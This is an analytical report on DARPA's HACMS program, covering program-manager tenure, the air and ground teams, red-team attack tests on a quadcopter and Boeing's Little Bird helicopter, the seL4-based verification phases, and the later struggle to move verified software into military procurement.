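| Agency and term | Design | Time left | Length of work | Share the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E, 3 years | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 50% |
| DARPA, 3 years | 12 months | 24 months | 54 months | 44% |
| DARPA, 4 years | 12 months | 36 months | 54 months | 67% |
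| DARPA, 5 years | 12 months | 48 months | 54 months | 89% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because they leave out the months an agency needs to collect proposals, choose among them and sign contracts. But 18 months is the upper end of ARPA-E's design time, and the agency can renew a manager's term, which would let the manager stay for the whole project. Elliott put the usual stay at DARPA at four to six years, which would cover most of a program like HACMS.

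Short terms weaken accountability. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a program's success or failure need not affect the manager's next job, but they add that researchers talk about managers, and a good reputation can lead to senior posts in research management. This incentive works best when results appear quickly. If a verification program produces a proof whose specification turns out to be too weak, the manager may have left years before anyone notices.

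In a small field, concern for reputation can also make a manager reluctant to end a project. Most of the former managers Piore and colleagues interviewed had gone back to their old institutions, some as ordinary professors. A manager in verification may therefore have to end a project led by someone who will later review the manager's own papers or grant applications.

### Who ran HACMS

Fisher was a DARPA program manager from 2011 to 2014, according to the Hertz Foundation, and presented HACMS to bidders in February 2012. If work had started that month and Fisher had stayed until the end of 2014, Fisher would have overseen 35 of the planned 54 months. The actual number must be lower, because DARPA still had to choose the teams.

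On the planned schedule, the second of the three phases could not have ended before February 2015. Fisher therefore left before the tests at the end of that phase, when Boeing's helicopter flew with the new software, and before the third phase began. John Launchbury and Raymond Richards then ran the program, but it is unclear exactly when each took over or what each changed.

The basic plan stayed the same when the program changed managers. In 2017 Fisher, Launchbury and Richards described the same phases and red-team attacks that Fisher had announced in slides five years earlier. The clearest change was in the third phase, when the researchers began working with a range of military programs that might use their results. The three managers attribute this to the success of the earlier phases, so it need not reflect a new manager's priorities.

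HACMS shows that a verification program can continue after the manager who conceived it leaves. Its design probably made this easier, because the phases and attack tests gave each successor a schedule and a way to judge the work. A program that depended on its manager's sense of which proofs were promising would be harder to hand over to a successor.

A change of manager can help a program, because few people are good at both starting something new and getting a technology finished and into use. Elliott calls the first kind of person a visionary and the second an organiser, whose work involves "knocking on a thousand doors" in the military bureaucracy. But successors have less reason to care about a program they inherit, and only a few years to pursue their own ideas. Elliott recalled thinking about the next program as soon as the last one was approved, and admitted taking on too many at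 once.

DARPA relies partly on outside consultants for its institutional memory. Piore and colleagues found that consulting firms with long ties to the agency, whose staff include some former program managers, train new managers and advise them throughout their terms. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which permanent staff provide continuity and contractors are temporary. The researchers conclude that much of DARPA's famous flexibility is an illusion, because the same advisers stay when managers leave.

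Former program managers sometimes return to DARPA. Fisher rejoined in October 2021, became head of the office that had run HACMS, and later left to lead ARIA. Her return brought back first-hand knowledge of the program after about seven years, but DARPA could not have counted on it.

Consultants can tell a new manager how DARPA writes contracts and why an earlier program made the choices it did. They are less likely to know why a kernel proof needs a particular invariant, or which lemmas will break when the code changes. The performers have that knowledge, but they can keep it intact only while someone funds their work on the proof.

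## Phases, milestones and attack tests in DARPA's HACMS program

HACMS is the best-documented case of DARPA applying its model to verification. Work began in August 2012 and ended with a demonstration in April 2017, close to the planned 54 months. The program managers, the researchers and the red team have all published accounts, which differ on how secure the vehicles were at the end.

### Budget and performers

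DARPA split the researchers into an air team and a ground team. The air team had $18 million for four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that built seL4. That is $4 million a year, or an average of $800,000 a year for each of the team's five organisations. The whole program cost more, because this figure excludes the ground team and the red team. DARPA charged the red team's contract to its budget line for information and communications technology. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists $371 million for that line in fiscal year 2014. If the air team's money came from the same line, its $4 million a year was about 1 percent of the total.

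| Team | Organisations | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Rockwell Collins, University of Minnesota, Galois, NICTA (later Data61), Boeing | A hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter |
| Ground | HRL (leader), NICTA, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, the universities of Illinois and Minnesota, Galois, the US Army's vehicle centre TARDEC | The GVR-Bot, a research robot, and a self-driving Heavy Equipment Transporter |
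| Red | Draper Laboratory, Assured Information Security (AIS), Oxford University | All of them |

At the 2012 bidders' meeting, DARPA said the teams would not compete with each other and that it did not expect to drop any of them between phases. This policy was much gentler than the go/no-go reviews of Heilmeier and Tether. Each phase ended with a delivery date and an attack, but a team whose vehicle failed could expect to repair it in the next phase. The teams therefore had little reason to hide weaknesses from the red team, which attended their design meetings.

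### Vehicles in pairs

Each team worked on an open research vehicle, which every researcher in the program could study and change, and a restricted vehicle, which only people connected with its owner could work on. Researchers tried their tools on the open vehicle first, and the owner's engineers then applied them to the restricted one.

The Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Its flight computer controls the aircraft, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++ and the flight software had 20,000 lines of C. The air team later gave its quadcopter two computers as well. A quadcopter doesn't need two, but the team wanted its results to carry over to the helicopter.

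This arrangement let university and foreign researchers contribute without seeing Boeing's proprietary code. It also tested whether people other than the inventors could use the tools. Boeing's engineers, who were not formal-methods specialists, did most of the work on the helicopter with some help from the researchers. Their work is some of the program's best evidence, because a tool that works only for its inventors is of little use to a manufacturer.

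### What the attackers could do

The red team's final report is Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017). AIS carried out most of the attacks. Its testers had six weeks for each attempt. They read the manuals and design documents, watched the vehicle operate, and guessed where the designers might have cut corners to meet a deadline. Then they took apart the software and hardware and tried each suspected weakness.

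DARPA gave the attackers the complete source code and unrestricted access to the vehicles, but their attacks had to work remotely. Fisher and colleagues explain that a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once, while physical attacks need more people and equipment as the number of targets grows. The air team also excluded radio jamming, which software cannot prevent, and attackers who had stolen an operator's identity. An authorised operator may have good reason to crash a military drone, so the software had to obey even that command.

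Draper Laboratory and Oxford meanwhile built formal tools for finding flaws in the other teams' code. Oxford's new model checker could search a puzzle-sized model with 1.2 trillion states in five hours, using 64 rented computers. Real vehicle code was harder to check. The final report's detailed example is a proof that a small program blinks two lights correctly, and the security tests of whole vehicles relied mainly on human testers.

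### Why HACMS did not count finished proofs

A proof that is 99 percent complete is not nearly as useful as a finished one, unlike a battery that gets 99 percent of the way to its cost target. Suppose a kernel has 100 functions, and a team wants to show that no program can ever write to another program's memory. The team first proves that an invariant holds when the computer starts, and then that each function preserves it. Only after proving this for all 100 functions can the team conclude that the invariant holds after any sequence of calls.

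If the team has proved 99 of the functions and the last one contains a bug, a single call to that function can break the invariant. The 99 finished proofs all assume that the invariant held beforehand, so none of them applies after that call. The percentage of functions proved is also a poor guide to the remaining work, because the team may discover during the last proof that the invariant is wrong and have to return to the other 99.

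A program manager could instead ask for finished pieces. Trustworthy Systems lists several, including a first formal specification of its component platform in November 2012 and an extended specification of seL4 in August 2013. These show that people are working, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they bring the program closer to a secure helicopter.

HACMS used complete vehicles for its main milestones. At the end of each phase, the red team checked whether the vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to attack. Both checks were necessary because a drone that ignores its radio is very secure but can't receive commands over it.

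### The baseline attacks

In February 2013 the red team told the other teams that it had taken control of every research vehicle. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and take over flying. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

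The attackers compromised the helicopter in less than an hour. Cofer and colleagues attribute this to configuration and memory problems in components from other suppliers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Its designers had built it for safety, which mostly means surviving accidental faults, and had not planned for an intelligent opponent.

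The red team gave its list of weaknesses to the researchers, who used it to decide what to verify. DARPA ruled some of these weaknesses out of scope. In particular, it decided early on that HACMS would not cover many aspects of communications security. This kept the program manageable, but weaknesses of that kind remained at the end.

### Phase 1: removing memory errors

At the start, the quadcopter ran one large block of software with no real-time operating system and no security. The air team gave it a slightly more powerful processor and then replaced the software piece by piece. NICTA wrote a small real-time operating system called eChronos. Galois designed a programming language, Ivory, and rewrote much of the flight control and radio code in it.

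Ivory prevents memory errors by leaving out the features of C that cause them. An Ivory program cannot request new memory while it runs, and all its arrays have a fixed length. Its pointers are never null, and programmers cannot do arithmetic on them. A compiler translates the program into C. Programmers get memory safety for all their code without proving it function by function.

By the end of Phase 1 the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. That is eight times the size of seL4, but most of it had a much weaker guarantee than seL4 does. Ivory guarantees memory safety, but an autopilot written in it could still steer the wrong way.

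The air team also proved two properties of the way the quadcopter handled messages:

- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Every valid message that reaches it eventually affects the motor controller.

A quadcopter that discarded every message would satisfy the first property, so the team also needed the second. Neither property covers messages blocked by jamming.

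To prove properties of the whole system, the team wrote a contract for each component, stating what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The decryption component might guarantee that it passes on only authenticated messages, and the flight controller might assume that it receives only those. A tool called AGREE, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, checks whether the components' contracts imply the system's contract. This lets engineers analyse a large design without looking at all the code together. But AGREE does not check that the code of the smallest components fulfils their contracts. Engineers have to establish this by other means, and Cofer and colleagues accept testing as one of them, so a "system-wide proof" can depend partly on tests.

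The red team attacked the new quadcopter for six weeks and could not disrupt it by radio. An expert at DARPA, which had paid for the quadcopter, called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The quadcopter had lost some functions in the rebuild. It could hold its altitude and direction, but its developers had rebuilt only about 80 percent of its satellite navigation between waypoints.

Boeing made a smaller change to the helicopter in this phase. It put seL4 on the mission computer and ran all the old software on top, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Klein and colleagues point out that this step adds no security by itself, because an attacker who broke into the old software would still control everything it controlled before. Boeing took the step so that it could divide the software up later.

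### Phase 2: unverified code behind a verified kernel

Most systems contain software that is too expensive to verify, such as Linux, which has millions of lines of code. HACMS therefore let unverified code run on the mission computer and used seL4 to limit the harm it could do.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability refers to one object, such as a region of memory or a communication channel, and states how its holder may use that object. The kernel keeps all the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them. A program without a capability for a region of memory has no way to read or change it.

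On the quadcopter, the camera software and the Wi-Fi driver ran on Linux inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine had a channel to a component that encrypted and authenticated messages, and only that component could reach the driver for the network to the flight computer. An attacker who took over Linux could wreck the camera software and send false data through the channel, but could not read the encryption keys or send commands directly to the motors.

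This argument needs several proofs and some assumptions. The seL4 developers had proved that no program can gain more access than the initial configuration allows or change data it has no right to change. The initial configuration must therefore be correct. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many for anyone to set up reliably by hand. NICTA's engineers used CAmkES, a tool that takes a diagram of components and connections and generates both the configuration and a proof that it permits only the connections in the diagram.

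This chain had gaps. The proof about the program that sets up the system at start-up covered only a model of that program, not its code. The proofs about communication code covered only one of the three kinds of connection that CAmkES offers. The engineers wrote the cryptography component in Ivory, which protects it from memory errors but does not show that it authenticates messages correctly. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proof that the whole system was secure.

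Boeing divided up the helicopter's mission software in a similar way. Klein and colleagues describe the method, in simplified form, as a sequence of steps:

1. Run all the old software in one virtual machine on seL4.
2. Split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
3. Rewrite the critical parts to run directly on seL4, and leave the rest on Linux.
4. Analyse the security of the whole system from its design and the quality of each part.

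They call this a "seismic security retrofit", after the way engineers strengthen old buildings against earthquakes. The owner can decide after each step whether more security is worth the cost. A manager can also use the steps as milestones, because the vehicle works after each one. This largely avoids being left with a half-finished proof. The kernel proof has to be complete, but the engineers can add verified components around the kernel one at a time.

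The red team's test was harder in this phase. The attackers again tried to break in remotely and failed. DARPA also gave them root access, meaning full administrator rights, to the Linux virtual machine to simulate an attack that had already succeeded against the camera software. After six weeks they had not escaped from the virtual machine or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

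The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, which addressed the common worry that verified software is too slow for real-time control.

### Phase 3: insiders, suppliers and a piloted flight

In the last phase, the researchers added software to limit the damage if other defences failed. A geofence monitors the vehicle's position and overrides other commands if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues say the team proved the functional correctness of the helicopter's geofence and of the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. Boeing also used Ivory to rewrite part of the flight computer's control software.

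The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, because seL4 and eChronos did not suit its hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer. The decision relies on this isolation, which makes the mission computer a single point of failure.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a routine mission on its own while the team staged two attacks from within its onboard systems. In one, a maintenance worker had plugged in an infected USB device, which tried to spread from the data logger and disable the camera. In the other, a supplier had hidden malicious code in the camera software, which tried to change the route and take the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected the flight,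 and the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

DARPA's *HACMS*, a later case study, presents this kind of test as proof of confidence and says the team was willing to "risk the lives" of two test pilots. The risk was smaller than this suggests, because a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over at any time, and the forbidden airspace was simulated. The flight was still demanding, because the new software had to control a real helicopter in real time. But engineers learned less about security from it than from the six-week attacks, since the team had chosen the flight's two attacks in advance.

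During this phase the researchers also studied how other military programs could use their work, including satellites and ground robots.

### What the red team found at the end

Draper Laboratory's final assessment was very positive about what the proofs covered. The attackers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components. The vehicles resisted most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

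But the attackers also found remaining weaknesses, some of which were errors in specifications. One aircraft, which Draper Laboratory does not identify, could leave its geofenced area, although the geofence was among the most carefully verified parts of the program. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had poorly modeled how quickly it could brake.

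A correct proof can allow such a crash if it rests on a false assumption. A vehicle that travels at speed v and slows down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose the specification assumes that a vehicle can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle should then stop within 10 metres, so the software can be proved safe if it starts braking 10 metres from an obstacle. If the real brakes slow the vehicle by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 17 metres and hits the obstacle.

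The attackers also found that nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles had a counterpart in the final versions. Draper Laboratory does not blame the tools, because DARPA had put much of communications security out of scope. But it warns that a system can remain highly vulnerable if its builders apply these methods to only some of its critical parts.

The attackers also found that people misused the tools. Non-experts could misunderstand what a tool had verified and believe their system was safer than it was. This matters because the program wanted ordinary engineers to build secure vehicles. Boeing's success shows that such engineers can use the tools, but Boeing's engineers could ask researchers for help.

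Other participants describe the results more favourably. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. They quote the praise from its final report but leave out the weaknesses. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, writes that after the baseline the red team was never able to disrupt the rebuilt vehicles. That summary covers only the quadcopter and the helicopter, so the braking problem does not contradict it. The geofence violation is hard to reconcile with either account, because by Phase 3 all of the quadcopter's software and most of the helicopter's was new. The red team had less reason than the others to make the vehicles look secure, so its account deserves more weight.

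### Were failed attacks a good milestone?

The attack tests showed a large improvement in terms a military customer understands, and exposed errors in the specifications. The regular deliveries also forced the teams to fit their parts together every 18 months, whereas the KSOS developers had put off linking specification, code and proof until it was too late.

The tests improved the vehicles as well as measuring them. In an early version of the quadcopter's radio code, the red team found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. Draper Laboratory reports that the researchers removed many such weaknesses during the program. Removing them was good engineering, but the later tests became less independent because the researchers had spent years learning how one group of attackers worked. A new group might have tried something else.

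A failed attack is also weak evidence that no attack exists. If a team this skilled would need a year on average to find a way in, with the same chance of success every week, it would fail in a six-week test about 89 percent of the time. If it needed only six weeks on average, it would still fail 37 percent of the time. The tests could therefore show that attackers now needed more than the hour they had needed with the original helicopter, but not whether a vehicle would take a year to break into or was impossible to break into. Proofs give stronger evidence for the parts they cover, because they also apply to attacks that nobody has thought of.

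Once attackers fail completely, the same test can no longer measure progress. DARPA solved this in Phase 2 by giving the attackers root access to the virtual machine. A manager who wants steady milestones needs a series of increasingly hard tests and has to plan them before seeing the results.

The tests do not show how much of the improvement came from formal verification. The air team also added authentication to a quadcopter that had none, removed old code and separated critical functions from the camera. Good engineers could have done much of this without proofs. For a fair comparison, HACMS would have needed a second team with the same budget to rebuild the quadcopter using a memory-safe language and an ordinary kernel, but it had no such team. If the red team had broken into that version and not into the verified one, the case for proofs would be much stronger. The isolation test is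 the clearest evidence for verification because it depended directly on seL4 and heavily favored the attackers, though a well-designed unverified kernel might also have survived the six weeks.

Milestones based on attack tests also encourage teams to use whatever methods stop the attackers with the least effort. In HACMS these were often memory-safe languages and isolation, and only a few components needed full functional correctness. This was probably the right choice for a program meant to produce secure vehicles. A program meant to reduce the effort large proofs take would need other milestones, because its teams could pass an attack test without improving their proof methods.

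The hardest proof HACMS needed, for the seL4 kernel, was also finished before the program began. DARPA could demand a working vehicle every 18 months because nobody had to verify a new kernel of that size first. A program that has to produce such a proof itself might reach its first attack test years later than HACMS did.

### The limits of "unhackable"

DARPA wrote in a later case study that "to this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked", and that participants in a challenge at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, failed to break into the drone. The challenge is useful evidence because it included people from outside the program. But the broader statement is DARPA's own, and it fits poorly with the critical communications weaknesses described in the red team's final report.

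According to the case study, the attackers in the helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. In their 2018 paper, Klein and colleagues report that seL4's proofs were current only for certain ARM processors. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept that computer, the helicopter ran a version of seL4 that the proofs did not cover. The quadcopter had an ARM processor, but it needed the version of seL4 that uses the processor's support for virtual machines. The current proof for that version covered functional correctness but not all the security properties. The isolation may have worked equally well on both aircraft, but if the helicopter kept its x86 processor, the evidence for its isolation would have come from testing.

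HACMS also assumed that the hardware was correct. In January 2018, nine months after the final demonstration, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let a program read memory it should not be able to access. A software proof that assumes the processor prevents such leaks does not rule them out. seL4's confidentiality proof also excludes timing channels, through which an attacker can infer secrets by measuring how long operations take.

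HACMS left physical attacks out of scope, except for the staged USB attack. It did not test how well the vehicles could resist an enemy who captured one and opened it up, although this is a realistic danger for an army.

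## Handing results to transition partners

DARPA does not buy or maintain equipment for the armed forces. When a program ends, its results stay in use only if a military service, a contractor or a commercial company pays for them. HACMS ended with two aircraft that had resisted weeks of attack, but one was a hobby quadcopter and the other a test helicopter. The methods could protect vehicles in service only if they appealed to the people who buy and upgrade those vehicles.

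### From a research budget to a procurement budget

A program manager can prepare for the hand-over while the program is running. The manager can include future users as performers, as HACMS did with Boeing and the Army's vehicle centre, TARDEC. The manager can also demonstrate the technology on the user's own equipment, or sign an agreement with a military service about what the technology must achieve and who will pay for it afterwards.

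It helps if the user already has a problem to solve. DARPA's RadioMap program addressed the Pentagon's stated goal of using the radio spectrum more efficiently. By the program's third phase, the Marine Corps was helping to test the system, as Defense One's *GAO* (2015) reports. In December 2024, the office that manages the Army's aircraft programs took over ALIAS, a DARPA program that automates much of a helicopter crew's work, according to Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*.

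Many technologies never reach a transition partner because research and procurement are funded from separate budgets. A research agency pays to show that something is possible, but a procurement office wants a finished product with a known price. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes the resulting "valley of death", in which buyers want more mature technology than research funders will pay for.

Timing makes the handoff harder because the services draw up their budgets roughly two years before they spend the money. A service that liked the final HACMS demonstration in April 2017 might have had to wait until 2019 for new funds for the technology. Even if the prototype is kept in storage, the people who understand its proofs have to find other work in the meantime.

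### The Government Accountability Office's audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined DARPA's hand-overs in *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015). DARPA successfully completed 150 programs between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but GAO could not determine what share had transitioned because DARPA defined and recorded transition too inconsistently.

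In 2013 GAO reported that Pentagon programs set up specifically to support transition had a self-reported average transition rate above 70 percent. In 2015 it found that half of 44 completed projects in the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program had reached a user. These rates are a poor guide to DARPA's, because most transition programs choose technology that is already fairly mature.

GAO also studied a random sample of 10 of DARPA's completed programs and identified four factors that helped them transition:

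- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- active collaboration with potential transition partners
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO considered demand and DARPA's lasting interest the most important factors, and both were generally visible when a program started. Its sample of ten programs is too small to show how much each factor matters, and it excluded programs that DARPA had cancelled.

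HACMS did well on three of the four. It met most of its technical goals, its partners worked inside the program, and DARPA kept funding formal methods afterwards. The fourth, demand, was weaker. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that in 2025 DARPA was still urging military managers to use its "idling" security tools. DARPA's request for information (*RFI*) even invited suggestions of military systems that the tools could improve.

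Mills and colleagues report that in July 2024 the Secretary of the Army, Christine Wormuth, flew on a helicopter equipped with ALIAS and then looked at one of the Army's own autonomous test helicopters. She first asked how to stop an enemy from hacking such aircraft. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, which had ended seven years earlier. The Army's leaders wanted this kind of protection but had not connected that need with a program that their own vehicle centre had joined.

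GAO blamed part of the problem on DARPA's management. The agency treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to program managers, who received little training in it. In its regular program reviews, the agency did not consistently check whether a manager had a workable transition plan. DARPA also rarely took part in the Pentagon's transition programs because it found their requirements hard to meet within three to five years.

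The audit recommended regular checks of transition plans, more training, and wider sharing of technical data from finished programs. The Pentagon declined to order any of these steps. It replied that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a program, had an office to help managers with it, and gave them training suited to their short tenure. By June 2018 GAO had closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA therefore continued to rely heavily on program managers for transition, though they may leave before a partner's money arrives.

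### What happened to the HACMS results

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how their work could help five kinds of military system. Fisher and colleagues write that every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies would be useful. Some studies also applied the technology to part of the system, often with HACMS researchers and the system's engineers working together. This gave the tools to likely users, but a report or a partial trial is far from a fielded system.

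The table separates studies and demonstrations from operational use. It draws on Fisher and colleagues and on two later DARPA accounts, including *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*.

| System | Study in Phase 3 | Demonstration | Operational use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's Little Bird | Not needed, as it was a HACMS vehicle | Flights under attack | None named |
| Small tactical ground robots | Yes | Tests on the GVR-Bot research robot | None named |
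| Kits that make military trucks autonomous | Yes | Tests on the Heavy Equipment Transporter, and a later DARPA report of success on convoy trucks | None named |
| Ships' control systems (operator interface) | Yes | None named | None named |
| Networked weapons | Yes | None named | None named |
| Satellites | Yes | DARPA reports success but gives no details | None named |

The last column may be empty because the armed forces prefer not to reveal what software their weapons run. But DARPA has been promoting these tools for years and has a strong reason to name any weapon that uses them.

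DARPA says that HACMS tools "have transitioned to parts of the U.S. government", and to defence and commercial companies. In *Provable Security*, the Pentagon official Forrest Shull (2026) counts over 20 successful transitions to military acquisition programs from DARPA's formal-methods work as a whole, but names none of them. The count is hard to interpret, because "transition" can mean anything from further development to use in combat. DARPA says that its tools went to the services "for further maturation and operational use", but doesn't say how many reached operational use.

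Two other accounts report less success. Albon writes that some tools reached funded military programs but that adoption "has been limited". Mills and colleagues call the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Mills was the Army's adviser to DARPA's director and was arguing for wider use of formal methods, so this assessment probably doesn't understate DARPA's results.

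The contractors seem to have kept more from HACMS than the military services did. Boeing's engineers had done most of the work on the helicopter, so the company ended the program with people who had used the tools on a real aircraft. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) names Boeing, Collins Aerospace (the successor to Rockwell Collins) and the engineering company DornerWorks as industrial users of seL4. The kernel is open source and has its own foundation, so a company can adopt it without waiting for a military order. Being listed as a user doesn't show that a company has put seL4 in a fielded weapon, since companies also use it in research projects.

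### Why military buyers rarely ask for proofs

Most new military technology struggles to move from research into use, but verified software faces additional obstacles. One is that buyers don't know how to ask for it. A contract for a radio can specify a range that an inspector can measure, but a contract for "formally verified software" specifies very little unless it states what the supplier must prove. In May 2026 Shull was still asking industry how the government should describe the requirements for a security upgrade, monitor progress and recognise success. Shull also cites the lack of clear policy rewarding formal methods as one reason they have been hard to transition.

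Certification favours evidence other than proofs. Aircraft makers certify software under DO-178, a standard based largely on evidence of a careful process, such as reviews and tests traced to each requirement. Fisher and colleagues say that such certification dramatically increases development costs, and suggest redirecting some of the effort to verification. A manufacturer that adds a proof but still has to run every test pays for both. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some testing with formal analysis, but they still have to convince the certifier that the analysis is sound.

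CompCert shows how slow certification can be. INRIA released the compiler in 2005, and work to qualify it for aviation was still under way when Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017. The National Academies now list Airbus among its users, so certification delays adoption but doesn't permanently prevent it. Still, the delay was at least twice as long as a typical DARPA program.

Contractors also lack proof engineers. The National Academies found that most developers of the best-known verified systems had a doctorate in a related field or were working towards one. DARPA acknowledges that its tools are less polished than ordinary development tools and take time to learn. Shull says the government lacks experts too, which makes contracts harder to enforce.

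The value of preventing attacks is also hard to estimate. Suppose a $10 million retrofit protects a system against an attack that would cost $200 million. If the retrofit lowers the annual chance of that attack by two percentage points, it saves $4 million a year on average and pays for itself in two and a half years. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it takes ten years. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell the two cases apart. Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but don't explain how DARPA arrived at it.

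Repairs after an attack, by contrast, have an obvious purpose. Fisher told reporters that the government spends billions of dollars on them, and attributed this to "learned helplessness", the belief that nobody can prevent software flaws.

Some commercial companies avoided these problems by offering reasons to verify code beyond stronger assurance. The National Academies describe this change among advocates at Amazon and Microsoft. Researchers at Microsoft and INRIA translated their verified code into readable C, so product teams could keep their usual tools. Amazon verified a new version of the software that decides who may access data in its cloud. The new version answers requests three times faster than the old one, a benefit managers can measure immediately. Amazon also runs the code itself, so it benefits from the proof it paid for.

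### DARPA's second attempt

DARPA has recently tried to create more demand itself. At a June 2025 meeting with industry, its deputy director, Rob McHenry, said that "Today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", according to Military Embedded Systems, but the agency's plans were more cautious.

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes the program's main effort as a set of projects that apply its tools to equipment already in use. DARPA and the military services share the cost. Each project lasts about 24 months and measures the resilience gained and the time, money and expertise needed. The results will go into a guide for other military programs. DARPA is paying for transition after the original research has ended, which is a change from its usual practice. Sharing the cost gives the service a reason to stay involved, and GAO had found that user commitment at the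 start helped projects in the Rapid Innovation Program to transition.

DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the first capstone covers the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. DARPA's tools can extract models of the software's behaviour from existing code, which lets engineers check more of the software during development. The tools can also produce evidence for airworthiness certification and for an Authority to Operate, the security approval a military system needs before use.

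This gives the Air Force a benefit it can measure. If the tools cut testing from 18 months to 12, managers will notice even if nobody ever attacks the drone. But the Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it had fewer technical and cultural barriers, so success with it may be weak evidence of how the tools would fare with more difficult aircraft or less willing organisations.

The results may also be useful on the Reaper for only a short time. The Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in the war with Iran and is now trying to field a cheaper successor sooner, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper after combat* (2026). A two-year project that started in June 2025 would finish in mid-2027. The tools and the engineers' experience could carry over to a new drone, but proofs about the Reaper's code would apply only to code the new drone reused.

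DARPA is planning further projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA. Mills and colleagues report that the Army is considering a group of related purchases instead of a single vehicle, which would make the project less dependent on the fate of one platform. DARPA is also offering smaller grants for 18-month projects that pair tool developers with defence contractors. A red team attacks each system before and after the developers apply the tools. Comparing the results should show how much security improved but, as in HACMS, not whether ordinary engineering could have achieved the same. Shull wants the Pentagon to compare formal methods with other ways of improving security, which would test this.

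### Have contracts come to require proofs?

In 2017, Fisher and colleagues hoped that HACMS would start a "virtuous cycle". Military agencies would require proofs of correctness in their contracts. Companies would learn to produce the proofs to win the work, then use the same skills to build safer civilian products, such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

Nine years later the Pentagon is still working on the first step. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a committee report, directs the Secretary of Defense to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production. When Shull presented the strategy in May 2026, it was still "pre-decisional", meaning the department had not approved it. Directions in a committee report do not have the force of law, and this one calls for a strategy rather than a rule requiring proofs in contracts.

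DARPA has come closer to such a rule in its own research contracts. Its *Request for Information* seeks comments on a draft guide that would help bidders without formal-methods expertise write a "Resilient Systems Implementation Plan". DARPA would use the guide in future calls for proposals. This could spread the methods among researchers, but DARPA's calls don't cover the contracts under which the services buy most of their equipment.

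For those contracts, Shull proposes five levels of deliverable, each more demanding than the last:

1. A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically from the software.
2. Descriptions of every valid input at every interface.
3. A certificate that the software is free of memory errors.
4. Models of the system, with proofs of stated properties.
5. A full specification of what the software must do, with proofs that it is secure against defined threats.

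In the same month, DARPA (2026) asked industry for ideas on a similar scheme in which the level of assurance would depend on a system's mission and budget. Graduated levels would let a buyer ask for something concrete without paying for a proof like seL4's. They also resemble the gradual retrofit of Boeing's helicopter, in which the owner could stop after any step.

The third level is probably the most promising one to require in contracts, because memory safety means nearly the same thing for every program. At the fourth level, each contract would have to state which properties matter. If the Pentagon adopts the scheme, contracts could therefore soon require some formal methods while full proofs remain rare.

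Companies adopted formal verification without waiting for military contracts, and Shull now wants industry experts to teach government programs what they have learned. The flow of expertise from government to industry that Fisher and colleagues expected has partly reversed.

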